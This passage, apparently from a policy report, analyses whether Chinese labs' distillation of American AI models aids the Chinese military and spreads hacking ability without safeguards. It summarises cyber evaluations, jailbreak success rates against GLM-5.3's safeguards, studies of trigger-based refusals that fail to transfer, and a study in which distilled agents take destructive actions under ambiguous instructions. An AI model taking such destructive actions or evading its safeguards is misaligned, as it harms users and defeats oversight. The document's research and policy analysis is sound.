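A bigger gap in the timing argument is that Moonshot could have distilled models other than Fable. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling earlier Claude models, and Moonshot would have had months to use their answers to fine-tune K3 or train its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also available before Fable. Kratsios wrote of a platform aimed at "U.S. models" in general, so he could be right about Moonshot's methods even if he was wrong to single out Fable.

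Moonshot therefore probably trained K3 partly on answers from American models, though the evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's from February, not anything officials published in July. Fable probably contributed little, since Moonshot had only a few weeks of its answers but several months of answers from Opus. An argument that Fable was decisive would have to explain what Moonshot did with its answers that it couldn't have done with Opus's.

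### What Moonshot built itself

The best evidence of independent work is K3's architecture. Moonshot couldn't have copied it from Claude's answers, which don't reveal how the model's layers are arranged, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's design.

Most language models use attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. In about three quarters of K3's layers, Moonshot replaced this with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The work in those layers grows only in proportion to the length, which makes it practical for K3 to handle a million tokens at once. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the published files that 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use attention over the whole text. Moonshot had used the same pattern in Kimi Linear, an earlier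 model with less than a fiftieth as many parameters.

Moonshot also changed how layers pass information along. Normally each layer works from a running total of all earlier outputs, in which the earliest ones get diluted. With Attention Residuals, as Moonshot calls them, a late layer can draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers.

Both ideas are older than Fable. Moonshot already planned to use Kimi Delta Attention in K3 when it launched K2 Thinking in November 2025, according to TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5*. 李 notes that Moonshot published its report on Attention Residuals in March 2026. K3 also borrows from other Chinese labs. Its remaining full-attention layers and part of its method for routing tokens come from DeepSeek's published work, according to genaiassembling.

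Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at Moonshot's rival OpenAI, criticized K3 because he thinks free weights reduce the returns on frontier research. But 李 reports that he conceded distillation alone couldn't explain the model's performance. Ball hasn't seen Moonshot's training data, and his concession doesn't rule out that distillation helped.

Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as K2, released a year earlier. The illustration in the previous section assumed the same yearly improvement for the whole field. If the figure is right, Moonshot's methods improved as fast as everyone else's, which is impressive for a company with far fewer chips but doesn't require a secret source of ability. Moonshot's explanations of the gain differ, though. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, credits the architecture, while the technical report also credits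 "refined training and data recipes". Better data could include answers from American models.

K3 is also very large. It uses more than twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and larger models trained on enough data are usually better. Training a model this size takes many chips, and Kratsios's other charge is that Moonshot obtained restricted Blackwell servers in Thailand. If it did, those servers could account for part of K3's strength, and distillation would account for less of it. The two charges are therefore competing explanations of K3's performance, although American officials presented them as parts of one offence.

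## Whether distilled models reach the Chinese military

Kimi K3 is a commercial product, but the Chinese army and police could also benefit from distillation. Military researchers can train their own model on answers collected from an American model, or the army can adopt a commercial model that a company such as DeepSeek has improved through distillation. Several military-linked teams have published papers naming the American model they trained on, though they built small models for narrow tasks. The army's interest in commercial Chinese models is much broader, but nobody has shown how much distillation improved those models for military work.

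### Researchers who train on American answers

In July 2026, two reviews of Chinese research found that researchers with military ties had used the outputs of American models. Sunny Cheung reviewed dozens of papers published between 2024 and 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, and Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents.

The clearest case is *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a small open-source model on GPT-3.5's one-sentence summaries of what pieces of code do. All six researchers belong to Unit 96941, a Chinese military unit in Beijing. Jamestown thinks the unit may be part of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

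In their paper, You and colleagues wanted an alternative to ChatGPT because using it means sending code to "an untrusted third party". A missile unit would have good reason to avoid sending its code out, although the abstract doesn't mention military software.

The project closely resembles earlier American work at the University of Notre Dame, described in Su and McMillan's *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (2023). Both projects used a 350-million-parameter model, and the two papers' abstracts match almost sentence for sentence. Jamestown quotes the Chinese team as reporting the same main result, no significant difference from GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision.

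Su and McMillan had GPT-3.5 summarise 2.15 million pieces of open-source Java code and published the summaries. Unit 96941 may therefore have downloaded its training data without ever using OpenAI's service. This is only an inference from the resemblance, and the unit may have collected its own summaries from GPT-3.5. But if it used the published data, the case involved no false accounts and wasn't illicit distillation.

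The Notre Dame experiment is also a rare measure of what a teacher model adds. Su and McMillan trained one copy of their model on 170,000 summaries by GPT-3.5 and another on summaries of the same code by human programmers. Raters preferred the GPT-trained copy in 71% of comparisons and the human-trained copy in 24%. Training on all 2.15 million examples took 10.5 hours on a single workstation. The resulting small model came close to GPT-3.5, with raters preferring GPT-3.5's summaries 52% of the time and the small model's 46%.

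Distillation therefore works well and cheaply for this task. But by 2025 Unit 96941 could also keep its code private by using its own computers to run coding models that DeepSeek and Alibaba had published. Such a model could have summarised the code without any training on GPT-3.5's answers.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has roots in the ordnance industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to make training data for a small model that classifies text. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. The university isn't part of the army, and the proposal doesn't show that anyone has used the classifier. Haiku was the smallest of the three models in its generation, and open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba matched it on general tests within a few months of its release. The researchers could probably have made similar data without Claude.

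Jamestown also describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand, and trained their own model on the results, reporting that this "greatly" improved the model. Here too, much stronger open-weight models were available by the time the paper came out.

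### Sorting the papers

The number of papers in the two reviews overstates how many military projects have distilled American models. Some of the researchers only shrank Chinese models to fit on drones, cameras or ships. Others studied ways to bypass AI models' protections, which is different from training on the models' answers. The table sorts six of the papers Jamestown cites.

| Researchers | What they worked on | American teacher model |
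|---|---|---|
| Unit 96941 | A small model that summarises code | GPT-3.5 |
| Xidian University and the People's Armed Police laboratory | Step-by-step reasoning | InstructGPT |
| North University of China | A text classifier | Claude 3 Haiku |
| A smart-city institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group | Fitting a large security model onto street cameras | None identified |
| The same group's 30th Research Institute | A survey of language models in cyber-threat analysis | None identified |
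| University of Science and Technology of China | Tampering with federated learning | None identified |

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. The University of Science and Technology team used distillation to make one participant's tampering harder to notice. Judging by the paper's title and Jamestown's own note, the work has little to do with copying Claude or GPT, though Jamestown presents it as an attempt to hide the distillation of a model.

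Jamestown also says that the 30th Research Institute used distillation to build tools for collecting intelligence and detecting malware. But the paper Jamestown cites is a survey of others' work, which isn't good evidence that the institute built anything.

Three of Jamestown's other notes seem to have been mixed up with one another. The note for the Claude classifier cites a paper about military command systems, while a paper on classifying text with limited hardware, which fits the classifier much better, is cited for a different claim. This is probably an editing error and doesn't mean the research is imaginary, but anyone who repeats those three claims with the names printed beside them will credit the wrong people.

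Most of the public-security research that Jamestown found involves distilling Chinese models. Jamestown argues that many of these were themselves distilled from Western models, partly because some Chinese models gave their name as Claude or an OpenAI model in response to researchers' trick prompts. Training on web pages could also explain those answers. Even if Jamestown is right about a model's origin, a camera system that recognises faces may not use anything the model learned from Claude.

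### Old and weak teachers

The American models in the clearest cases are old. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022, and GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT later that year. But Jamestown argues that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish a study, so these papers describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024. It considers the papers "the floor of current PRC capabilities, not a ceiling".

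The delay explains why the newest American models are missing, but not why the researchers used weak ones. GPT-4 had been out for three months when Su and McMillan collected their summaries in June 2023. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in the same month as the much weaker Haiku. The Chinese researchers seem to have picked a cheap teacher model that was good enough for a small project, as academics elsewhere do.

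A secret, well-funded military programme would probably choose better models to distill, and it wouldn't publish the results. Jamestown points out that Chinese institutions have reasons to hide their use of American models, including the embarrassment of relying on them while China's leaders promote technological self-reliance. The papers therefore can't rule out a larger effort, but they aren't evidence of one.

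Readers can test Jamestown's argument against papers from 2026 and 2027. If military researchers kept distilling the best American models they could reach, the teacher models in those papers should be far stronger than GPT-3.5.

However, military researchers may have had less reason to use American models since January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. A military laboratory can run R1 on its own computers and collect its full reasoning without revealing its questions to an American company. Claude would still be attractive for skills in which closed models are well ahead, such as hacking, but for routine work a Chinese teacher model is now easier to use and often better than the American models used in these papers.

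### What the army asks for

The army's interest in commercial AI is easier to document because it publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Toner leads, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. These include requests for systems to detect submarines, make deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

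The 9,000 requests cover far more than language models, including robots, virtual-reality equipment, data storage and many systems that process sonar, radar or satellite images. Training on Claude's text would do little for most of these. Most of the requests were for small sums, often with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell which projects had worked.

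IAPS cites this study as a reason for the government to act against distillation, because the army's requests included DeepSeek models. The dates weaken this argument. The requests stop in December 2024, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek's distillation began in late 2024. DeepSeek released the original V3 only in the last week of the two-year period, so most of the DeepSeek models a unit could have requested came out before the alleged campaign.

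Requests from 2025 are more relevant. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several:

- In March, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models". Its functions were to include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
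- In May, a military laboratory asked for 16 restricted Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B for electromagnetic and infrared modelling.
- In August, a unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information, write reports, analyse flight paths and compare images.

Other units asked for DeepSeek models to command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack" and propaganda. McFaul and Bresnick mention that DeepSeek's models were "reportedly" distilled from American ones, but they don't discuss this further because their argument is about chips.

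The May request shows that these models can have both Chinese and American origins. DeepSeek has never published a 70-billion-parameter model built entirely by itself, so the laboratory almost certainly meant a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. That model was distilled, but its teacher was Chinese and its base was an American model that anyone could download.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), an earlier Jamestown study, found dozens of army procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek. That is a tiny share of the roughly 4.5 million notices the army's procurement site posts in six months, at about 25,000 a day, though most of those notices presumably have nothing to do with AI. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build the DeepSeek-based tools.

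Reuters also reviewed tenders and could not verify all of the ones Jamestown had seen, according to Taipei Times (2025), but it found a dozen from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. These are enough to confirm that the army wants DeepSeek's models, even though the exact number of tenders is uncertain.

CNAS cites Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese company on a DeepSeek-powered system. This is more worrying than an anonymous request for translation software because the unit's purpose is known and hostile.

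### Doubts inside the army

Chinese military researchers disagree about whether DeepSeek is ready for combat. Cheung and Lau found that some, including experts at the army's National University of Defense Technology, praised it for running on Chinese chips and using less energy than models like GPT-4. Critics at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy said that R1 was too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes produced unstable or risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at other defence institutes complained of delays and of tests too small to prove much.

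Some of these papers seem to be based on little experience with the models. The academy's experts recommend V3 for small platforms because they consider it more compact than R1, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two have the same number of parameters. Neither would fit on a small drone. Such papers may therefore be unreliable as descriptions of what the army can do.

Some practical use has nevertheless begun. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

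Chinese police are also testing DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau describe trials in which it analyses faces, vehicles and crowds on video, combines case files and writes incident reports. They say that most applications are still pilots and that officers mainly use the model to draft documents. For the claim about drafting, they cite a 2024 book, which is too early to describe how police used DeepSeek in 2025, so the claim is plausible but poorly supported.

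### What distillation added

Without distillation, the Chinese military would still have had capable models. It could have used a somewhat weaker version of DeepSeek or an open-weight model from another company, including an American one.

The Chinese military had already shown that it could use American open-weight models. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions. The team included researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, the military's main research institution. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 military dialogue records that they had assembled from the internet.

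ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA that American researchers had trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The test favoured ChatBIT, since it had trained on military material and the scoring mostly counted words shared with a reference answer. Even so, the result suggests that for a specialised military task, training on data about the subject can help more than training on answers from a stronger general model.

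ChatBIT wasn't the only case. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, judged that China's army and defence industry had very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models, including open-source ones, for intelligence work. Stopping distillation would not keep them from using models that American companies release for free.

American open-weight models aren't a perfect substitute for Chinese ones, because the Chinese military prefers domestic technology and many of its requests require it. The quality of China's own models therefore matters. But the qualities that DeepSeek's military supporters praise, such as low computing costs and compatibility with Huawei's chips, come mostly from its engineering. They also value its reasoning, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment suggests that it could have developed much of that through reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics.

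By Anthropic's figures, how much a lab distilled Claude is also a poor guide to how useful its models are to the army. DeepSeek dominates the public tenders, yet it ran by far the smallest of the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of much larger operations, appears in only one of the tenders that Reuters found.

How much distillation matters depends on the task. By August 2025, many open-weight models could do the translation, document writing and question answering that the unit requested that month, so distillation probably added little for these tasks. The same is true of police reports. Surveillance and censorship can seriously harm people in China, but showing that they endanger the United States requires a further argument.

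An ordinary open-weight model can also write propaganda fairly easily. Unit 61716 would benefit more from a better model if it wanted to hold long, personalised conversations with thousands of people in Taiwan, or to plan a campaign and adjust it as people responded. The skills DeepSeek allegedly sought from Claude don't closely match these tasks. The nearest was avoiding politically sensitive answers, which is useful for a chatbot in China but not obviously for persuading people in Taiwan.

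A gain from distillation would matter most for hacking, because small differences in coding ability can determine whether a model finds a flaw at all. The Anhui unit's cyber-range request is therefore the most troubling. But when the unit published its notice in March 2025, the first Claude model on the agencies' list was too new to have contributed much to DeepSeek's models, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o might have.

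But the unit asked for a system that could work with large models in general, so it could presumably install newer ones as they came out. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial labs would also slow the army, since those labs build the country's best models. Their argument is about chips, but it applies equally to distillation. If distilling Claude brings a Chinese model with strong hacking skills forward by two months, the army can have that model two months sooner, even if installing it takes another six. The gain would be larger in 2026 than in 2025, because both the Chinese models and the campaigns to distil American ones have grown.

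## Whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities without safeguards

When a developer publishes a distilled model's weights, criminals can download them as easily as armies can. This is why Anthropic and Kratsios both object that distillation spreads American models' abilities without their safeguards.

Distillation causes this harm only if the student model gains dangerous abilities, above all in hacking and biology, without also learning the teacher's refusals. It must also leave the world worse off than open release alone would, since anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its refusals.

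### What a distiller can copy

American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter questions and answers, monitor for misuse and ban abusive accounts. Toner told senators that this layered approach has had "mixed success".

The only safeguard a distiller can copy is the model's refusals. The filters and account checks run on the company's servers and aren't part of the model, so a student model could imitate Claude perfectly and still have none of them. Anthropic is therefore right, almost by definition, that some safeguards get lost. But a Chinese model built without distillation would lack Anthropic's filters too, so their absence isn't a harm that distillation causes.

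### Whether hacking ability passes to the student

Distillation can pass coding skill from teacher to student but might not pass on hacking skill, because a well-guarded teacher should refuse to write an attack. Kimi K3 at first seemed to fit this pattern. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined it in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench as its main test. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each.

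K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, which the testers ran with their outer safeguards switched off. The American models ran code of their own choosing on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

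The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A lab that trained on Fable's answers would get plenty of good web pages and ordinary code but few working attacks. But a lab that hadn't distilled any model and hadn't worked much on hacking would get similar results.

Moonshot closed much of the gap within three months, at least on its own test. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed cyberattack material from the training data, then compared the model with a version trained on the full data. Each model was given a short hint, the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

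| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came from broad coding data. That is slightly overstated, since Moonshot traced part of the ability to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. But the model was still strong at hacking after Moonshot removed those tasks. A distiller who collects millions of Claude's harmless programming answers may therefore gain hacking skill even though Claude refuses to discuss attacks. This inference is uncertain because K3.1 Pro started from K3, whose pre-training data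 presumably included plenty about computer security.

The comparison also partly supports the sceptics. K3 had allegedly already learned from American models, yet it solved only a third of the tasks. Moonshot credits the later gains across K3.1 Pro's abilities to a much larger round of reinforcement learning. Maier notes that Moonshot doesn't describe the training data, so American models' answers may have contributed, but the gains could have happened without them.

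Moonshot made the cuts because it thinks open weights should not advance the frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro is still worse at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a real limit that a Chinese lab set voluntarily, but it will rise each time an American company releases a model that is better at hacking.

### Students that beat their teachers

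In April the security researcher Noah Lebovic challenged Kratsios's statement that distilled models don't match the originals. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes ten scenarios in which a model must find and exploit a flaw that his team had already found. One of the flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws weren't public, so no model could have memorised them.

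Z.AI's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model Z.AI had allegedly distilled to make it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also did better than Opus 4.6, and a small Qwen model that can run on a laptop in compressed form beat it in some scenarios. The change was recent, since the large Qwen 3.5 had done badly on the same scenarios despite good public benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still ahead of GLM 5.1.

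Lebovic's result rests on only ten scenarios, and a UK government study was less favourable to Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.2. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it equalled Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Even so, Lebovic's result is a good reason not to assume that a distilled model must be much weaker than the original.

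Lebovic's test is much weaker evidence that distillation made GLM 5.1 dangerous. When a student model beats its teacher, the teacher's answers alone are unlikely to have taught it everything it learned. The rest most plausibly came from the student's own reinforcement learning. Distillation might have given GLM 5.1 a better start, but the test can't show how much of its final skill came from that.

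Z.AI's next release, GLM-5.3, raises the same difficulty. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model at the time, only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

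Z.AI probably did not collect many answers from a model with such restricted access. It could have learned from GPT-5.5, which was sold publicly and which UK AISI ranks with Mythos Preview for its jump in hacking ability. NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Z.AI of distilling GPT-5.5. But Z.AI was also improving quickly. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attacks as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's attack-code ability, AI safety body finds").

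### Biology

The evidence on biology is thinner and concerns models' willingness to answer more than their ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would still count as a failure of safeguards.

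GLM-5.2 is close to the American models in general scientific knowledge, scoring 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Making a weapon also takes practical skill, so this score doesn't show that the model could help someone make one. It also doesn't show that the model's knowledge came from distillation, and Anthropic's February report didn't list biology among the skills that Chinese labs wanted from Claude.

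### Whether refusals pass too

A student model can imitate a refusal only if its training data contains one. A lab that wants Claude's coding skill asks about code, and it will probably throw away any refusals because they are useless as worked examples. The student then learns nothing about how Claude responds to requests for help making a poison.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) offers some experimental support for the claim that distillation can pass on abilities without safeguards. The researchers started with teacher models that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Student models trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' output probabilities could pick up much more. Both kinds of student gained benchmark skill, and some skill transferred even when the teacher had written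 only sequences of numbers.

A Chinese lab that distils Claude through an API gets text, so it gets the combination Anthropic fears, in which the skill transfers and the refusal mostly doesn't. But a refusal tied to an artificial trigger is rarer and stranger than an ordinary refusal to help with a crime. A lab that deliberately collected ordinary refusals could probably teach them to its model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites earlier work that did this, along with two 2025 papers suggesting that, without such refusals, training on text from a well-behaved teacher may leave the student less safe.

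Distillation doesn't harm every kind of good behaviour equally. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models that learned to reason from a teacher with ordinary assistants:

| Behaviour | Ordinary assistant | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies to harmless prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Agreement with stereotypes, harmless prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Leaks of private data under one form of attack | 96.5% | 49.7% |

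The distilled models became more prone to stereotypes but much better at protecting private data. These results are weak evidence about whether distilled models would help with hacking or weapons, which is the danger that worries Anthropic. But they do count against a general rule that distillation destroys safeguards.

Distillation can also transfer bad habits without anyone noticing. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), models distilled from unsafe teachers became more likely to take a destructive action when their instructions were ambiguous, although they mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem. The experiment covered four habits and two families of models. Its results give labs a reason to choose teachers carefully, and Claude would probably be safer in this respect than a carelessly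 trained open model.

A distilled model can also keep the ability to recognise a harmful request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four base models to separate harmful prompts from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to the versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. The classifiers' scores on the main test changed by only about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The study didn't measure refusals, and the classifiers relied partly on alarming words. But the result suggests that a developer who wants a distilled model to refuse harmful requests could make use of this retained ability.

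### What the Chinese developers chose

Chinese developers add refusals, but not consistently. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten long tasks that involved building an attack for no stated purpose. Moonshot's safeguards didn't stop K3 from attempting such work either.

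GLM-5.3 seems easier to misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and all of those techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.AI, and they tested a different model from the one CAISI found fairly resistant, so the two results don't prove that Z.AI's safeguards got worse.

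A distilled model's safeguards depend partly on the lab that trains it. GLM-5.2 refuses more biology questions than its Chinese rivals do, although their developers are accused of distilling the same American models. DeepSeek, which allegedly had Claude write censorship-safe replies, could have collected refusals about weapons in the same way. Anthropic's claim that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards is therefore reasonable as a prediction about how these labs behave.

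### When anyone can download the weights

Open release matters more to safeguards than distillation does. UK AISI explains that a developer can't monitor or ban users who run the model on their own computers, or reliably filter their requests. Users can often reverse refusal training easily, and the developer can't recall their copies. CAISI therefore treats its own refusal tests as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

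If a Chinese lab copied all of Claude's refusals into an open-weight model, the refusals would still discourage casual misuse, but a capable criminal group could remove them. The same would be true of an open-weight model that an American company built without distilling another company's model. Chinese labs increasingly prefer closed models for their best work. Copied refusals would offer more protection in those models because the developer could combine them with filters and account checks.

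Distillation can plausibly make a dangerous ability available to everyone sooner. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws. If distillation saves Chinese labs two months, defenders would have six to nine months without it. Losing two of those months would be a real harm, though Moonshot's reinforcement learning explains K3.1 Pro's progress at least as well as distillation does.

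Cheaper models also let more people afford attacks. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost UK AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Its low price is probably due more to DeepSeek's efficient design than to anything it learned from Claude.

Stronger open models haven't yet led to an obvious wave of attacks. According to Lambert, as reported by Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.AI published its weights. But a month is a short time, and attackers rarely reveal which model they used. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least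 once, although that was the firm's best result for an open model.

Defenders can use the same abilities, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Z.AI says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). This makes people safer only if the projects' maintainers fix the flaws before attackers find them.

### Tests that could settle the matter

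Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation transfers or removes safeguards and which kinds of access matter most, in addition to the questions about dangerous abilities and open-weight substitutes. CAISI already has tests for hacking and refusals, but so far it has used them on finished models, so the results can't separate the effects of distillation from those of everything else the developer did.

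CAISI could separate them by training three copies of one open model to code, one on Claude's answers, one on an open-weight teacher's answers and one on the model's own correct solutions. It would then give each copy the same amount of reinforcement learning and test it on ExploitBench and the refusal tests. If the copy trained on Claude's answers was no better at hacking than the others, blocking distillation would do little to slow the spread of that skill.

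CAISI could train another copy of the student model on Claude's answers with all security material removed, much as Moonshot filtered its own data. If that copy became nearly as good at hacking as the one trained on everything, Claude's refusals to discuss attacks would offer little protection against distillation, and Anthropic would have to rely on keeping distillers out. CAISI could also test how the level of access affects what the student learns by varying whether the training data included only answers, summaries of the reasoning or, with Anthropic's help, the full reasoning and probabilities.

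CAISI would have to repeat these tests often, since GLM-5.3 came out only about two months after GLM-5.2.

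## Whether theft law, sanctions and other measures fit the threat

Nobody has run those tests, so lawmakers and companies have to choose a response without knowing how much distillation adds. Theft law fits the use of a model's answers badly, though many American officials call distillation theft. Laws against fraud and hacking fit the false accounts much better.

### Whether distillation is theft

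Sokhansanj reviews the main kinds of intellectual property and finds that copyright and patents offer little help. Copyright could protect the software behind Claude, but a distiller receives only text. American law doesn't treat an AI system as an author, so text that Claude writes has no copyright unless a person contributed enough to it. Patents cover particular inventions. Training on a model's answers doesn't in itself copy an invention, and the leading labs haven't claimed that it does.

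Trade-secret law comes closer to fitting the threat. It protects valuable information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Anthropic guards its weights and training methods, but it gives Claude's answers to anyone with an account, so a distiller who collects those answers normally takes nothing secret.

The companies' best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a competitor allegedly used a program to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. Although anyone could request a single quote, the Eleventh Circuit let a trade-secret claim go ahead because the defendants had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten Compulife's business. Anthropic could argue that 16 million answers likewise reveal far more than any ordinary customer would see.

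Sokhansanj thinks the comparison fails because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved allegations of copied code. The quotes were part of the secret itself, but Claude's answers aren't part of its weights.

He says the case would be different if the distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities. If CNAS is right that some prompts can extract hidden reasoning, a claim over that reasoning would be much stronger than one over ordinary answers, because companies keep the reasoning secret.

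The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more promising because it concerns how someone gets into a computer system. But the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's rules. The Court held that he hadn't broken the Act because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, an ordinary customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks a contract but probably not this law.

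Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to get protected records from a state website. The closest equivalent is a distiller who uses stolen API keys. One who opens new accounts after Anthropic has banned the old ones may also be breaking the Act. The case is harder to make against a Chinese developer that disguises its location and registers under an invented name but pays its bills.

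CNAS is more confident that distillers and their suppliers break the law. It says using false credentials may also be wire fraud, which means lying over electronic communications to obtain money or property. Selling the credentials may be a crime too, and the payments could count as money laundering. Paying full price isn't a defense by itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that lying to obtain a deal can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend the victim any financial loss. But prosecutors would have to persuade a court that Claude's answers count as property.

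Even a strong case might not lead to arrests. CNAS's main example of enforcement is a civil suit Microsoft brought in December 2024 against a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Just Security concedes that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under any law.

### Lawful but dangerous, unlawful but trivial

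The legality of distillation is a poor guide to its danger. Unit 96941, the Chinese military unit that built a code summariser, may have trained it on data that American researchers had published for anyone to use. Training on that data would be lawful however the unit used the summariser.

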